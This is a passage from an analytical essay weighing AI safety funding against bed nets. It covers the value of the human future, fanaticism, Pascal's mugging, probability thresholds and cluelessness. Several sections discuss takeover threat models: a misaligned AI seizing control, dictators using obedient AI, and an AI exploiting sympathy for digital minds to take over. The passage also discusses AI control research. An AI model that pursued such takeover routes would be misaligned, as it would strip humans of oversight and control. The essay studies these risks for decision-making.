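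We therefore can't dismiss Barnett's point about large AI populations, even if it is probably wrong. The best reply is that we should allow for the same possibilities in the human future. If unaligned AIs could run ten times as many happy minds, perhaps people with aligned AI could too, and some of them would want to. It would be a mistake to compare an Earthbound humanity with an ASI that fills the galaxy.

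### Whether the human future would be good

Vs could be small or negative. Brauner and Grosse-Holz first imagine that humanity spreads today's world through space. Most people say their lives are good. But 93% of farmed animals live on factory farms, where their lives are probably not worth living, and many wild animals die painfully soon after birth. There are about 10,000 times as many wild vertebrates as people, and at least 100 million times as many insects and spiders.

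The total depends on how much each animal counts. It is positive when Brauner and Grosse-Holz weight animals by their number of neurons, but negative when they use the square root of that number, which gives small animals much more weight. A creature with a millionth of our neurons then counts for a thousandth as much as a person instead of a millionth. Nobody knows which weighting is right, if either is, so this calculation can't determine even the sign of Vs.

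Brauner and Grosse-Holz put more hope in what future people will want. Technology will give people much more power to get what they want, and those who care about others mostly wish them well. If some people use their resources to create happiness and far fewer use theirs to create misery, the happiness should outweigh the misery, even if most people do neither. Brauner and Grosse-Holz conclude that settling space looks good on most views that value wellbeing, though not on an overwhelming majority of them.

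However, people have often caused great suffering without wanting to. Factory farming exists because people like cheap meat, and a prediction a century ago that moral progress would soon reduce the harm we do to animals would have been badly wrong. AI workers could be the next example. Bradley and Saad (2025) argue in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment* that AI development has to avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating AI systems that merit moral consideration. If 85 trillion digital minds one day ran on Earth, they would outnumber today's human population by about 10,000 to one, and their treatment would largely determine whether the human future was good.

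A good deal also depends on how much weight suffering gets. Suppose a share s of all experience is suffering, the rest is equally intense happiness, and suffering counts w times as much. The future is then good only if:

(1 − s) > w × s, which means s < 1 ÷ (1 + w)

If suffering and happiness count equally, up to half of all experience could be suffering and the future could still be good overall. If suffering counts ten times as much, the limit is 9%, and if it counts a hundred times as much, the limit is 1%. Some people think that no amount of happiness can make up for the most extreme suffering, so they would consider almost any very large future bad. They can point out that under totalism, a world with a vast number of people in torment can be better than one where everyone flourishes, as long as it also contains enough people whose lives are barely worth living. Philosophers call this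 the Very Repugnant Conclusion. But rejecting such trade-offs is also hard to accept, because a single case of extreme suffering could then outweigh a galaxy of good lives.

One common response to these doubts is to keep humanity alive and let wiser descendants decide whether to settle space. *The option value argument doesn't work when it's most needed* points out that this fails in the worst futures, because the people or AIs in charge would be indifferent or malicious and would not stop. Brauner and Grosse-Holz estimate the value of this option at 0.07, on a scale where they are 90% confident that the future's value lies between −0.9 and 0.9. That is too small to settle whether the future is good.

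*We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (Bentham's Bulldog, 2026) proposes a different way to get wiser decisions. People would first build aligned, well-tested AIs whose values can change as they reflect, then leave most high-stakes decisions to them. Under this proposal, the best outcome for humanity is also largely run by AI. Vs and Vc would differ because of the kind of AI in charge and whether people chose to trust it.

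### When people seize power

An entrenched human dictatorship also counts as an ASI catastrophe, so safety work that only replaces an AI takeover with a human one does not lower p.

Suppose a programme makes AI systems more obedient and thereby prevents an AI takeover in 1 in 100,000 cases. In 30% of those cases, a dictator uses the obedient system to seize power instead. Δp is then only 0.7 in 100,000. If an AI takeover is worth 15 points and a dictatorship 20, the average gain per takeover prevented is:

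0.7 × (100 − 15) + 0.3 × (20 − 15) = 61 points

Without the dictators it would be 85. If a dictatorship is worth −50 points, the gain falls to 40.

It is hard to say whether a human or an AI takeover would be worse. A dictator would probably care about some other people and might want to be admired by a thriving population. But human rulers can also be vengeful or sadistic, and a struggle for absolute power tends to favour ruthless people. An AI with unfamiliar goals is less likely to want anyone to suffer, but it may not want anyone to be happy either. So the range of possible outcomes seems wider for a human takeover, in both directions. For a programme that makes AI systems obey whoever controls them, the estimate of Δp should include the risk of a human takeover. Work on systems that refuse to help with a coup reduces the risk of both kinds of takeover.

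### Why a pessimist might still support the programme

Someone who expects the human future to be bad might seem to have no reason to prevent an ASI catastrophe. Brauner and Grosse-Holz explain why this doesn't follow, using two imaginary people. Ana thinks that human settlement of space would do more harm than good, and Chris thinks the opposite. With some invented values, and an empty universe at zero, their views compare as follows:

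| | Human-run future | AI-run future | Gain from preventing an AI takeover | Gain from preventing a deadly asteroid impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | −10 | −50 | 40 | −10 |
| Chris, if AIs would have fairly good lives | 50 | 20 | 30 | 50 |
| Chris, if AIs would suffer | 50 | −20 | 70 | 50 |

Ana may well want to stop the asteroid to save the people it would kill, but she has no reason to stop it for the sake of the distant future. An AI takeover, however, would replace a bad future with a worse one instead of the empty universe she prefers. She therefore gains 40 points by preventing it, more than Chris gains if he expects the AIs to have fairly good lives. Brauner and Grosse-Holz think work against misaligned AI is probably worthwhile even on the moral view most sceptical of preventing extinction, because a misaligned AI would probably settle space too.

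Ana's conclusion depends on her belief that an AI-run future would be worse than a human one. If she thought that an ASI would build very few minds capable of suffering, she might value its future at −2, and preventing the takeover would then make the future 8 points worse. She might also think that half of all takeovers would lead to a universe without feeling, worth zero, and the other half to one worth −100. The average would still be −50, but preventing a takeover of the first kind would make the future 10 points worse, while preventing one of the second kind would make it 90 points better. So before she gives the programme any money, she needs to know which takeovers it would prevent.

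## Deciding how to treat tiny probabilities

The expected value of the billion-dollar programme depends on two small probabilities. One is its 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing catastrophe. The other is the probability we give to futures with enormous numbers of lives. Even if that probability is minute, those futures can account for most of the average number of lives at stake.

A single donor has a far smaller chance of making a difference. If the effect is proportional to the money, a donation of 10,000 dollars to AI safety has a 1 in 10 billion chance of preventing the catastrophe. With 10^14 lives at stake, it still saves far more lives in expectation than the same donation to bed nets. But it will almost certainly achieve nothing, whereas a donor to bed nets can expect to save two or three people.

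Fanaticism is the view that any sure gain is worse than an arbitrarily small chance of some large enough gain. Anyone who maximises expected value and sets no limit on how good an outcome can be has to accept this view.

### Pascal's mugging

The best-known objection to fanaticism is a story that the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky invented and Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal's mugging*, turned into a dialogue. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to bring back far more money tomorrow. Pascal refuses. He thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the mugger would repay ten times the sum, and a much lower chance that he would repay 2,000 times the sum.

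The mugger then says he has magic powers. Pascal's wallet holds 10 livres, which are worth one happy day to him, and he puts the chance that the mugger can and will keep any promise at 1 in 10 quadrillion. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days:

10^18 days ÷ 10^16 = 100 days

Pascal can't find a mistake in the calculation, so he hands over the wallet. The offer is finite, so he can't blame the strange mathematics of infinity. Finding bigger promises less believable, as he did with the money, protects him only if his credence falls at least as fast as the promise grows, and it is hard to see why it should for every number the mugger could name.

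In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a stranger in a pub wants Pascal to buy him a pint. His argument relies on plausible facts about the long-term future and the tiny chance that an everyday action will affect it. This is much closer to the donor's situation than the original mugger's appeal to magic.

### Reckless, timid or intransitive

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that giving up expected value isn't enough to avoid the problem. In its example, a dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years and has a 99.9% chance of working. Each further trade multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 trades, the person has a ticket for 10^50,000 years with less than a 1 in 10^21 chance of working, and dies that night.

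The same thing can happen to a funder who could save 250,000 people for certain with nets. Suppose each trade doubles the number of lives saved but makes success a tenth less likely:

| Trades | Lives saved if it works | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 250,000 | 100% |
| 1 | 500,000 | 90% |
| 10 | 256 million | 35% |
| 50 | 2.8 × 10^20 | 0.5% |
| 110 | 3.2 × 10^38 | 1 in 108,000 |

After 110 trades, the funder's chance of winning is roughly the same as the programme's chance of success, and the prize is within the range of Newberry's estimates for a settled galaxy.

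Beckstead and Thomas prove that any theory of such choices must be reckless, timid or intransitive, all of which are unattractive. A reckless theory implies that one should accept every trade, and so give up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something enormous, which is nearly the same as fanaticism. A timid theory implies that one should refuse some trade because it slightly lowers the probability of winning, however much larger the prize becomes. An intransitive theory implies that each ticket is better than the one before but that the last is not better than the first.

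In *Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024), the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel replies that people managed without formal decision theory for most of history and can set it aside when it leads to paradox. That seems reasonable for tickets worth 10^50,000 years. It is less helpful for a funder choosing between bed nets and AI safety, who still needs a way to tell when the theory has stopped working.

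### Wilkinson's defence of fanaticism

Wilkinson (2022), in *In Defense of Fanaticism*, accepts the reckless conclusion. In his example, a donor can spend $2,000 on bed nets and save one life for certain, or fund research into computing with positronium, a form of matter that will be common in the far future. The research might have a 1 in 10^100 chance of making infinitely many happy lives possible. Wilkinson thinks the research is the better choice, and he distrusts our intuition to the contrary because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study, many respondents thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk.

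Wilkinson's arguments don't assume expected value theory. One relies on a rule about scale, that if saving one life for certain is better than a 90% chance of saving two, then saving ten for certain should be better than a 90% chance of saving twenty. Wilkinson shows that anyone who rejects fanaticism must either break this rule or accept a sudden jump somewhere, where a chance of saving a whole galaxy is no better than a slightly higher chance of saving one person, even if the two probabilities are as close together as we like.

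The argument he finds most convincing involves the ancient Indus Valley. We know little about how well people lived there, so we are uncertain about the total value of everything that ever happens. A safe option adds a small benefit for certain, while a risky one has a tiny chance of adding a huge benefit. For any target total, the safe option makes the difference only if the world would otherwise fall just short. If our uncertainty about the past is wide enough, this is less likely than the risky option paying off in a world that would otherwise miss the target, so the risky option is more likely to reach the target.

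With the right kind of uncertainty, the risky option gives the better chance of reaching any level of value we might care about, so it is hard to deny that it is better. But if opponents of fanaticism learned exactly what had happened in the Indus Valley, they would no longer think so, whatever the facts were. They therefore have to choose the risky option now while knowing that learning enough about the Indus Valley would change their minds. Wilkinson thinks this is more absurd than fanaticism.

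Wilkinson reports Tarsney's view that our actual uncertainty about how many planets have life is great enough to justify many such gambles at probabilities as low as 1 in a billion, and probably much lower. If Tarsney is right, even people who reject fanaticism may have to accept gambles at the programme's probability of 1 in 100,000.

### Russell's objection

Russell's *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (2021) shows that the general principles behind these arguments lead to contradictions. One such principle, which Beckstead and Thomas use in their case against timidity, is that events in a distant galaxy should not affect which of two options here is better.

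Russell imagines a lottery W in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. If this takes n tosses, W creates 2^n happy lives. Lotteries X and Y have the same probabilities but always create one life fewer, so each has a 1/2 chance of one life, a 1/4 chance of three, a 1/8 chance of seven and so on. W is clearly better than either. By the principle, W here and another W in a distant galaxy must be better than X here and Y there.

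Now let an extra coin link the results. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates twice as many as W, minus one. If it lands tails, X and Y swap. Both lotteries still have the right probabilities, but together they always create:

1 + (2W − 1) = 2W

This is exactly what two copies of W create, so they would have to be better than an identical result. If only the number of happy lives matters, the principle can't be true in general.

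The Indus Valley argument has a similar problem. It assumes that we shouldn't prefer an option if we know we would drop the preference whatever we learned. But fanaticism allows lotteries that are better than any of their possible prizes. A person could prefer one such lottery to a slightly worse one, and know in advance that, whatever prize they won, they would wish they had chosen the other. So the assumption, in its general form, counts against fanaticism.

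More limited versions of both principles still support fanaticism, though Russell finds it hard to say why we should believe only those. He doesn't know whether fanaticism is true, which seems the right conclusion about probabilities of 1 in 10^100. But the contradictions depend on lotteries with no largest prize, so they are a much weaker reason to doubt a calculation with a 1 in 100,000 chance of saving 10^14 lives.

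### Ignoring small probabilities

The philosopher Bradley Monton argues in *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* that we should treat very small probabilities as zero, whatever is at stake. The idea goes back to the eighteenth century. Buffon set the threshold at 1 in 10,000, the chance that a 56-year-old man would die on a given day, because sensible people ignore that danger. Condorcet chose 1 in 144,768. Monton suggests 1 in 2 quadrillion, though he thinks reasonable people can choose different thresholds.

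If we apply these thresholds to the chance of making a difference, they lead to very different results:

| Threshold | Does the programme count? | Smallest contribution that counts |
|---|---|---|
| Buffon: 1 in 10,000 | No | $10 billion |
| Condorcet: 1 in 144,768 | Yes | $691 million |
| Monton: 1 in 2 quadrillion | Yes | 5 cents |

Another philosopher, Nick Smith, argues that we may ignore small probabilities because nobody can calculate with perfect precision, so any decision rule must allow a margin of error. If we may ignore a probability of zero, we may also ignore one very close to it. Wilkinson replies that the new rule would need its own margin of error, and so on, until we could ignore everything.

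*Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future* (Kosonen, 2023) examines how probability thresholds would affect longtermism, the view that effects on the far future matter greatly or even most. In an interview, *Longtermism and Tiny Probabilities*, Kosonen explains the answer by discussing three ways to apply these thresholds.

A threshold could apply to the probability of the catastrophe itself, but Ord's estimate for AI is 1 in 10, far above any threshold in the table. The chance of a catastrophe in any particular hour is tiny, but it would be absurd to ignore every hour in turn and conclude that there is no risk. One way to avoid this mistake is to rank the possible outcomes from worst to best and ignore only the extremes at each end. Extinction usually falls between those extremes, so it still counts.

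A threshold could also exclude space settlement and digital minds. Kosonen thinks enough future people would remain without them, as in Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate.

Kosonen takes the third argument most seriously, which is that an individual's chance of making a difference may be small enough to ignore. She replies with an example in which an asteroid is heading for Earth. Many defence systems could each try to stop it at a small cost, each with a tiny chance of success. If every operator ignores that chance, the asteroid will almost certainly hit, even though the systems together would probably have stopped it. A sensible rule therefore has to take account of what others do, and so should let donors count their joint effect. In the running example, 100,000 donors giving 10,000 dollars each have a combined 1 in 100,000 chance of making a difference.

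This reply also helps distinguish AI safety from the mugging. Even if every victim of such a mugger paid up, it would be very unlikely that any of them got the happy days they were promised. But Buffon's threshold would exclude the whole billion-dollar programme, so the programme's supporters would have to count the field's other spending too.

Thresholds have more general problems. In the simplest version, a tiny chance of a prize is no better than no chance at all. Beckstead and Thomas point out that, even in a more careful version, a chance of creating 10^80 lives is no better than a chance of creating one life if the first chance is just below the threshold and the second is just above it. Cibinel (2023) argues that any precise way of ignoring small probabilities leads either to verdicts much like fanaticism or to circular preferences. A threshold still makes sense as a rough rule for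 people who can't estimate tiny probabilities well, but it's much less convincing as an account of what matters.

### A ceiling on value

A theory can also avoid fanaticism by limiting how good an outcome can be. Suppose no future is worth more than a trillion happy lives. The programme is then worth at most 10^-5 × 10^12 = 10 million future lives. That works out to 100 dollars per life, which is still 40 times better than nets. With a ceiling of 25 billion lives, the programme and nets are equally cost-effective. For the programme to be a million times better than nets, the ceiling must be at least 2.5 × 10^16 lives.

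Deciding what counts towards the ceiling is difficult. About 120 billion people have been born so far, so if their lives count, a ceiling of 100 billion lives might leave no room for improvement. Beckstead and Thomas object that helping hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty can't be trivial just because things went very well in remote galaxies long ago.

A ceiling on value also makes some long shots the better choice. In another of their examples, historians in a utopia are almost certain that the past was as good as the present, but can't rule out a conspiracy to hide its horrors. If the past was good, the world is already near the ceiling and further benefits add almost nothing. So an act that helps a few people only if the conspiracy theory is true may be better than one that helps everyone if it is false.

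Limiting the value of good outcomes doesn't limit the harm of bad ones. Russell considers a formula that gives n happy lives a value of −2^(−n). Each extra happy life adds half as much as the one before, and the total never rises above zero. But if unaffected people elsewhere must make no difference to our choices, the same formula must also apply to miserable lives, whose total value falls without limit as their number grows. A tiny chance of vast misery then outweighs almost everything else. Someone with this view would judge the programme mainly by whether it prevents futures full of suffering.

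### Two kinds of risk aversion

Many people would rather save ten lives for certain than toss a coin to save either nine or eleven. Whether this kind of caution favours the programme depends on what we want to be cautious about.

Suppose we are averse to bad outcomes for the world. A simple way to model this is to square the probability of doing at least as well as a given outcome, which gives more weight to the worse ones. With the 0.1% risk in the running example, the programme raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 99.9% to 99.901%. After squaring, the increase is:

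0.99901² − 0.999² ≈ 0.00002

This is twice the original Δp, so the programme is worth two billion lives instead of one billion. Safety work is worth more to cautious people because it is a kind of insurance.

Now suppose that we are averse to making no difference. We square the programme's chance of success, and it is worth:

(10^-5)² × 10^14 = 10,000 lives

Nets save 250,000 people for certain, so they come out 25 times better. The result also depends on how we divide the money. If 100,000 donors each apply this rule to their own 1 in 10 billion chance, their donations together are worth a tenth of a life.

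This seems a good reason not to use the rule. The rule puts the donor's wish to have achieved something above the interests of the people at risk, who have no reason to care which donation saves them. It doesn't avoid fanaticism either, because a large enough prize can make up for any squared probability. With 10^18 lives at stake, the programme would again be 400 times as good as nets under the rule.

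Aversion to bad outcomes can also count against preventing extinction if the human future might be terrible. Suppose it has a 60% chance of being worth 100 points and a 40% chance of being worth −100, with extinction at zero. Its expected value is 20 points, but after squaring it is:

−100 + 0.6² × 200 = −28 points

A cautious person with these beliefs would not want to prevent extinction for the sake of the far future, but would have a strong reason to prevent a takeover that leads to lasting misery.

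Zhao argues in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value* that we should consider whole series of decisions, over which all but the most risk-averse people would want us to maximise expected value consistently. If we take 100,000 independent gambles, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of success, there is a 63% chance that at least one succeeds. This is less reassuring for AI safety, because its projects are not independent. For example, if alignment is impossible, all the projects that depend on it will fail.

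### Whether AI risk is a Pascal's mugging

In a 2015 Vox article, the journalist Dylan Matthews compared the case for work on AI risk to Pascal's mugging. He argued that Bostrom's figure of 10^52 future lives could justify almost anything. In his example, a $1,000 donation might lower the risk by 1 in 10^17, which would make it an excellent use of money, or by 1 in a number with dozens more zeros, which would make it worthless, and nobody could tell which was right. The blogger Scott Alexander replied that people add zeros like these without thinking about how confident they would have to be to justify such numbers.

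In the running example, 1,000 dollars lowers the risk by 1 in 100 billion, which is a million times Matthews's larger figure of 1 in 10^17. Someone who accepts his figure for 1,000 dollars would have to think that a billion dollars lowers the risk by only 1 in 100 billion. That could be true, since so little evidence bears on Δp, but they would need an argument for it.

The usual reply to Matthews's objection is that the probabilities are not tiny. The survey by Grace and colleagues gave a median risk of 5%, and people routinely pay to reduce their own risk of death by 1 in 100,000. *Pascal's mugging*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares work on such risks to voting. An average American had about a 1 in 60 million chance of deciding the 2008 presidential election, yet few people think voters are falling for a Pascal's mugging. In the running example, a donor would have to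 give about $1.7 million to have the same chance of making a difference. Smaller donors can still reason as voters do, since each contributes to something that many people together have a fair chance of achieving.

This is a good answer to the worry about making a difference, but it says nothing about the credence in enormous futures. The programme saves such a future only if it prevents a catastrophe and humanity then goes on to have that future, so the two probabilities multiply:

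| Future | Lives in it | Credence | Contribution to expected lives | Chance that the programme saves it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earth for a billion years | 10^17 | 0.1% | 10^14 | 1 in 100 million |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 1% | 10^25 | 1 in 10 million |
| Solar System | 10^27 | 1 in a billion | 10^18 | 1 in 100 trillion |
| Milky Way with digital minds | 10^45 | 1 in 10^21 | 10^24 | 1 in 10^26 |

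Someone who gives settling the Solar System a 1% chance can believe that the programme is a million times better than nets without relying on a tiny probability. Someone who gives it a one-in-a-billion chance can reach the same conclusion only by giving full weight to a 1 in 100 trillion chance. The probability in the bottom row is even lower than the one Pascal gave the mugger in the original thought experiment. A sceptic who ignores the last two rows and expects humanity to stay on Earth is left with 10^14 lives, which is enough for the programme to beat nets, but not by a factor of a million.

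## Deciding what to do when effects cannot be estimated

Someone who gives tiny probabilities their full weight still needs to know whether the billion-dollar programme makes a catastrophe less or more likely. Some philosophers doubt that anyone can know this. They think we are often clueless, meaning we have no good grounds to say whether an action's overall effects are better or worse than an alternative's.

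### Simple and complex cluelessness

*Cluelessness* (Greaves 2016) starts with someone who stops to help an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which is enough to change which child some of them conceive that day. Everything those children and their descendants do is then a consequence of the good deed. These effects don't fade with time, and they are very unlikely to cancel out. If each one is equally likely to be good or bad, their total tends to grow with the square root of their number, so a million effects typically add up to about a thousand times the size of one. The chance that helping the old lady makes the world worse is therefore close to 50%.

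However, the effects cancel out in expectation. For every story in which helping her leads to a murderous dictator in the 22nd century, there is an equally plausible one in which walking on leads to one. We should give both stories the same probability, which leaves only the benefit to the old lady. Greaves calls this kind of uncertainty simple cluelessness and thinks it is harmless.

The philosopher James Lenman objects that the rule behind this step, which gives equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favours none of them, contradicts itself. If we know nothing about a book's colour, the rule gives red a probability of 1/2 when the alternative is "not red", but 1/10 when we list ten colours. Greaves replies that only the unrestricted rule fails, and that medical trials depend on something like it. That seems right when the stories match exactly. (*The Cluelessness Objection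 Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails, which would make the problem worse.)

In complex cluelessness, the stories don't match. We have some reasons to think that the unforeseen effects favour one option, other reasons to think that they favour the alternative, and no clear way to weigh them. Take a government that is considering whether to restrict exports of advanced AI chips to a rival country. These considerations favour the restriction:

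- The rival trains weaker systems, so the leading developers can spend longer on safety without being overtaken.
- Fewer groups can build ASI, so there are fewer chances for a reckless one to do it.
- Control over the supply of chips gives the government something to offer in a later agreement.

These count against it:

- The rival builds its own chip industry, and the government loses its influence.
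- Scarcity rewards methods that need less computing power, which makes ASI harder to control through chips.
- Resentment makes a treaty less likely and a war more likely.
- ASI arrives in a single country, where a small group may find it easier to seize power.

No item on one list is the exact opposite of an item on the other, so we have no reason to assume that the two lists cancel out. Funding alignment research raises similar questions, since it might speed up AI capabilities or give false reassurance.

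### Imprecise credences

One response is to stop using a single probability. Someone with an imprecise credence has a whole set of probabilities, containing every one that the evidence allows. Suppose the evidence about the billion-dollar programme allows any Δp from −1 to +2 in 100,000, and the catastrophe would destroy all the value at stake. The expected number of lives saved is then:

| Lives that count | Lowest value | Highest value |
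|---|---|---|
| People alive today (8.2 billion) | −82,000 | 164,000 |
| 10^14 future lives | −1 billion | 2 billion |
| 10^24 future lives | −10^19 | 2 × 10^19 |

Counting more future lives widens the range of the programme's expected value but doesn't settle whether that value is positive or negative. It can even leave us unable to rank options that we could rank before. If only present people count, nets are better than the programme for every Δp in the range, because they save 250,000 people. With 10^14 future lives, the programme is far better than nets at one end of the range and far worse at the other.

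This is different from a tie. If the programme and nets were equally good, saving another thousand people would make the programme better than nets. But adding a thousand lives to a range from −1 billion to 2 billion leaves the comparison as unclear as before.

We also need a new rule for choosing, because a set of probabilities doesn't give us a single expected value to maximise. The maximality rule permits an option unless some alternative has a higher expected value under every probability in the set. With 10^14 lives at stake, it permits both the programme and nets. A more cautious rule is to pick the option with the best worst case. This would exclude the programme, but people who follow the rule must act as if the most pessimistic estimate were correct.

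### Bednets are no refuge

A funder might respond by choosing nets, whose benefits are well known. Mogensen (2019), in *Maximal cluelessness*, argues that this doesn't avoid the problem. He compares the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes nets, with the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which spends about $7,500 on average to give a seriously ill child a treat, such as a day as Batman's sidekick.

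Saving children's lives affects the size of the population. Studies disagree about how much, because parents may have fewer children when more of them survive. A larger population could strain the environment or produce more inventions, and either could slightly change the risk of extinction. With 10^14 future lives at stake, raising that risk by 2.5 in a billion would cancel out the 250,000 lives that a billion dollars of nets saves.

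Mogensen thinks a reasonable set of probabilities will include some on which Make-A-Wish does more good. Under the maximality rule, even someone who cares only about doing the most good may then donate to either charity. He expects the same to hold for work on AI risk, because there is so little evidence that it achieves its aims. He admits he can't prove the set must be so wide, and he is inclined to believe the usual rankings of charities are right. But he knows of no decision theory that supports those rankings without understating our uncertainty.

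This is a good reply to anyone who uses cluelessness to argue for bed nets over AI safety. If all long-run effects count, we are clueless about the overall value of both options. Nets are the better choice only if we may set aside the effects we are clueless about, and that assumption needs its own defence, because those effects may be by far the largest.

### Possibilities nobody has considered

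DiGiovanni (2025), in *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness*, adds that we haven't thought of many possible outcomes and picture the rest only vaguely. For example, "a misaligned ASI takes over" covers both worlds where it makes paperclips everywhere and worlds where it leaves people a share of the galaxy.

He illustrates the problem with research on AI control, which aims to prevent AI systems from causing harm even if they have bad goals. In one version of his model, the research changes the probabilities of four futures. The values are on an arbitrary scale, and only the value of benevolent human rule differs between the last two columns:

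| Future | Change in probability | Value, if benevolent rule goes very well | Value, if it goes less well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI in charge | −2 points | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Benevolent humans in charge | +1 point | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Malevolent humans in charge | +0.1 points | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| Anything else | +0.9 points | 0 | 0 |
| **Effect of the research** | | **+0.0058** | **−0.0122** |

The research prevents the same number of takeovers in both cases but does harm in one of them. It does good only if benevolent human rule is worth more than 1.42, about twice as much as AI rule, because half of the prevented takeovers lead to futures worth nothing or less. In other versions, the research makes a takeover more likely, for instance by making companies complacent.

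DiGiovanni says the numbers are "pulled out of thin air" and that this is the point, since he sees no reason to prefer narrower ranges. The model shows how easily the sign can change, but not that the evidence allows such wide ranges. A reader who is confident that benevolent people would do much better than a misaligned AI can reject the last column.

Greaves and MacAskill accept that we are unaware of many possibilities. In their example, people in the Middle Ages who wanted to improve the far future might have tried to spread Christianity by force, because the benefits of science had not occurred to them. But Greaves and MacAskill think we can add a category for "all the other possibilities I haven't thought of" and otherwise calculate as usual. DiGiovanni answers that we have no principled way to give this category a value. We can't assume that its contents cancel out, or that they resemble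 the possibilities we know, because we tend to notice ideas that interest us or circulate among our friends. For example, people who campaign for the welfare of digital minds out of kindness may not have noticed that this could help a misaligned AI win people's sympathy and take over. Once we notice this risk, it is unclear how many more like it we should expect.

DiGiovanni's later essay *Cluelessness* (2026) concludes that concern for everyone's good gives us no reason to prefer any action to any other, but adds that other values, such as honesty and compassion, can still guide us. The first claim seems too strong. *The Train to Arbitraryland* gives the counterexample of a button that is guaranteed to have catastrophic consequences overall, which we clearly shouldn't press. The example is contrived, but it shows that some comparisons are possible, and it is hard to say which others are.

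### Ignorance about whether the future is good

In *Axiological Cluelessness*, Kruus (2025) applies the idea to the value of the future. Experts' political forecasts are little better than chance about five years ahead, and even population and climate projections rarely go much beyond a century. Kruus argues that we may therefore know nothing about whether the future will be good or bad in thousands or millions of years. If every utopia has an equally plausible dystopia, the future has a 50% chance of being good and an expected value of zero. Preventing extinction would then be valuable only because it saves the people alive at the time.

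Kruus tests this on Millett and Snyder-Beattie's estimates for spending against biological catastrophes, which Thorstad also recalculated. Originally, extinction would cost 10^16 years of life. Without future generations, it costs 8 billion people about 50 years each, or 4 × 10^11 years. Global health charities are again the benchmark, at about $100 per year of life:

| Estimate of the biological risk | Original cost per year of life | Kruus's result | Corrected result |
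|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | $0.13 to $5 | $32 to $126 | $3,100 to $125,000 |
| Middle | $18 to $50 | $4,500 to $12,600 | $450,000 to $1.25 million |
| Lowest | $31 to $1,600 | $7,900 to $395,000 | $780,000 to $39 million |

Kruus's costs need correcting because the years at stake fall by a factor of 25,000, so the costs should rise by the same factor. Most of them rise by a factor of only about 250, apparently because the calculation omits that the spending removes just 1% of the risk. Only the most favourable of Kruus's six figures still beats the charities, and none does after the correction.

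Kruus also finds that a 50.1% chance of a mostly good future is enough for the spending to beat the charities on four of the six figures. If the missing 1% is restored and good and bad futures are the same size, the required chance rises to about 66%.

The running example is much more sensitive. If the chance of a good future is exactly 50%, the programme saves 82,000 present people and does less good than nets. With 10^14 future lives at stake, it does more good than nets if that chance is just 50.01%. The objection therefore holds only if good and bad futures are almost exactly equally likely, and the evidence doesn't support that. People mostly try to make things better, yet they have also caused great suffering without meaning to. These are different kinds of reasons, so this looks like complex cluelessness, which calls for a range of probabilities. If the chance of a good future ranges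 from 40 to 60%, the programme's effect on future lives ranges from −200 million to +200 million, rather than being zero.

Kruus accepts that Greaves and MacAskill's argument about a civilisation that exists whether or not an ASI takes over is fairly robust, but thinks it makes only catastrophes with astronomical suffering overwhelmingly important. However, someone who knew nothing about the far future would also not know whether an AI-run civilisation would be worse than a human one.

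### Acting on a best guess

Greaves and MacAskill don't think any reasonable set of probabilities includes one on which AI safety work saves fewer lives than nets, though they are less sure of this than they are about a single best estimate. They also say it would be "overly pessimistic" to think that safety work is no more likely to succeed than to backfire, which is plausible for work with a clear mechanism. But the example they reject as unreasonable is a probability on which safety work has a tiny positive effect. A probability on which the effect is negative is a more serious threat to their case, and they say little about why a reasonable set would exclude it. They list cluelessness among the weakest points in their case.

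Lewis (2023), in *Complex cluelessness as credal fragility*, holds that we can still estimate the effects, but that our estimates are fragile, meaning new evidence could easily change them. In passages that DiGiovanni quotes, Lewis argues that people make better decisions when they settle on precise numbers, and that our record of beating chance on hard political forecasts gives us some reason to trust our guesses here.

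A pair of bets devised by the philosopher Adam Elga supports Lewis. Suppose the chance of rain could be anything from 10 to 80%. The first bet pays $15 if it stays dry and costs $10 if it rains. The second pays $15 if it rains and costs $10 if it stays dry. Anyone who takes both is certain to gain $5. But each bet has a negative expected value at some probability in the range, so the maximality rule allows a person to turn down both, one after the other. Mogensen accepts that this is a drawback, but thinks the alternative rules have drawbacks too.

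Everyday decisions provide another argument for acting on best guesses. Greaves notes that choosing a career, having children and going to war all involve conflicting reasons that nobody knows how to weigh, yet we don't usually conclude that we have no reason to prefer one option. DiGiovanni replies that we understand such decisions much better, and that having to choose doesn't give us a reason to prefer one option over another.

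Even slight skill at predicting whether a project will raise or lower the risk would be enough to give funding a large expected value. Suppose a funder's projects each change the risk by 1 in 100,000, and the funder is right about the direction 51% of the time. With 10^14 lives at stake, each project saves 20 million lives in expectation, or one life per $50 if the project costs a billion dollars. But a funder who is right only 49% of the time loses 20 million lives per project in expectation, and nobody can check which kind of funder they are. The forecasting record comes from questions resolved within a few years, so it is decent evidence that we can judge whether a project makes a takeover less likely, but much weaker evidence that we can judge its effects over a million years.

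### Research before funding

If the problem is a wide range, research might narrow it. Suppose the programme either lowers the risk by 2 in 100,000 or raises it by 1 in 100,000, and let q be the probability that it lowers it. In units of 1 in 100,000, the expected reduction is:

- Funding it now: 2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1
- Studying it first, and funding it only if it helps: 2q

If the study is free and always right, studying first is better than either starting the programme immediately or doing nothing, for every q between 0 and 1. So studying first passes even the maximality rule, which the programme does not. If q is 50% and 10^14 lives are at stake, the study doubles the expected gain from 500 million lives to a billion.

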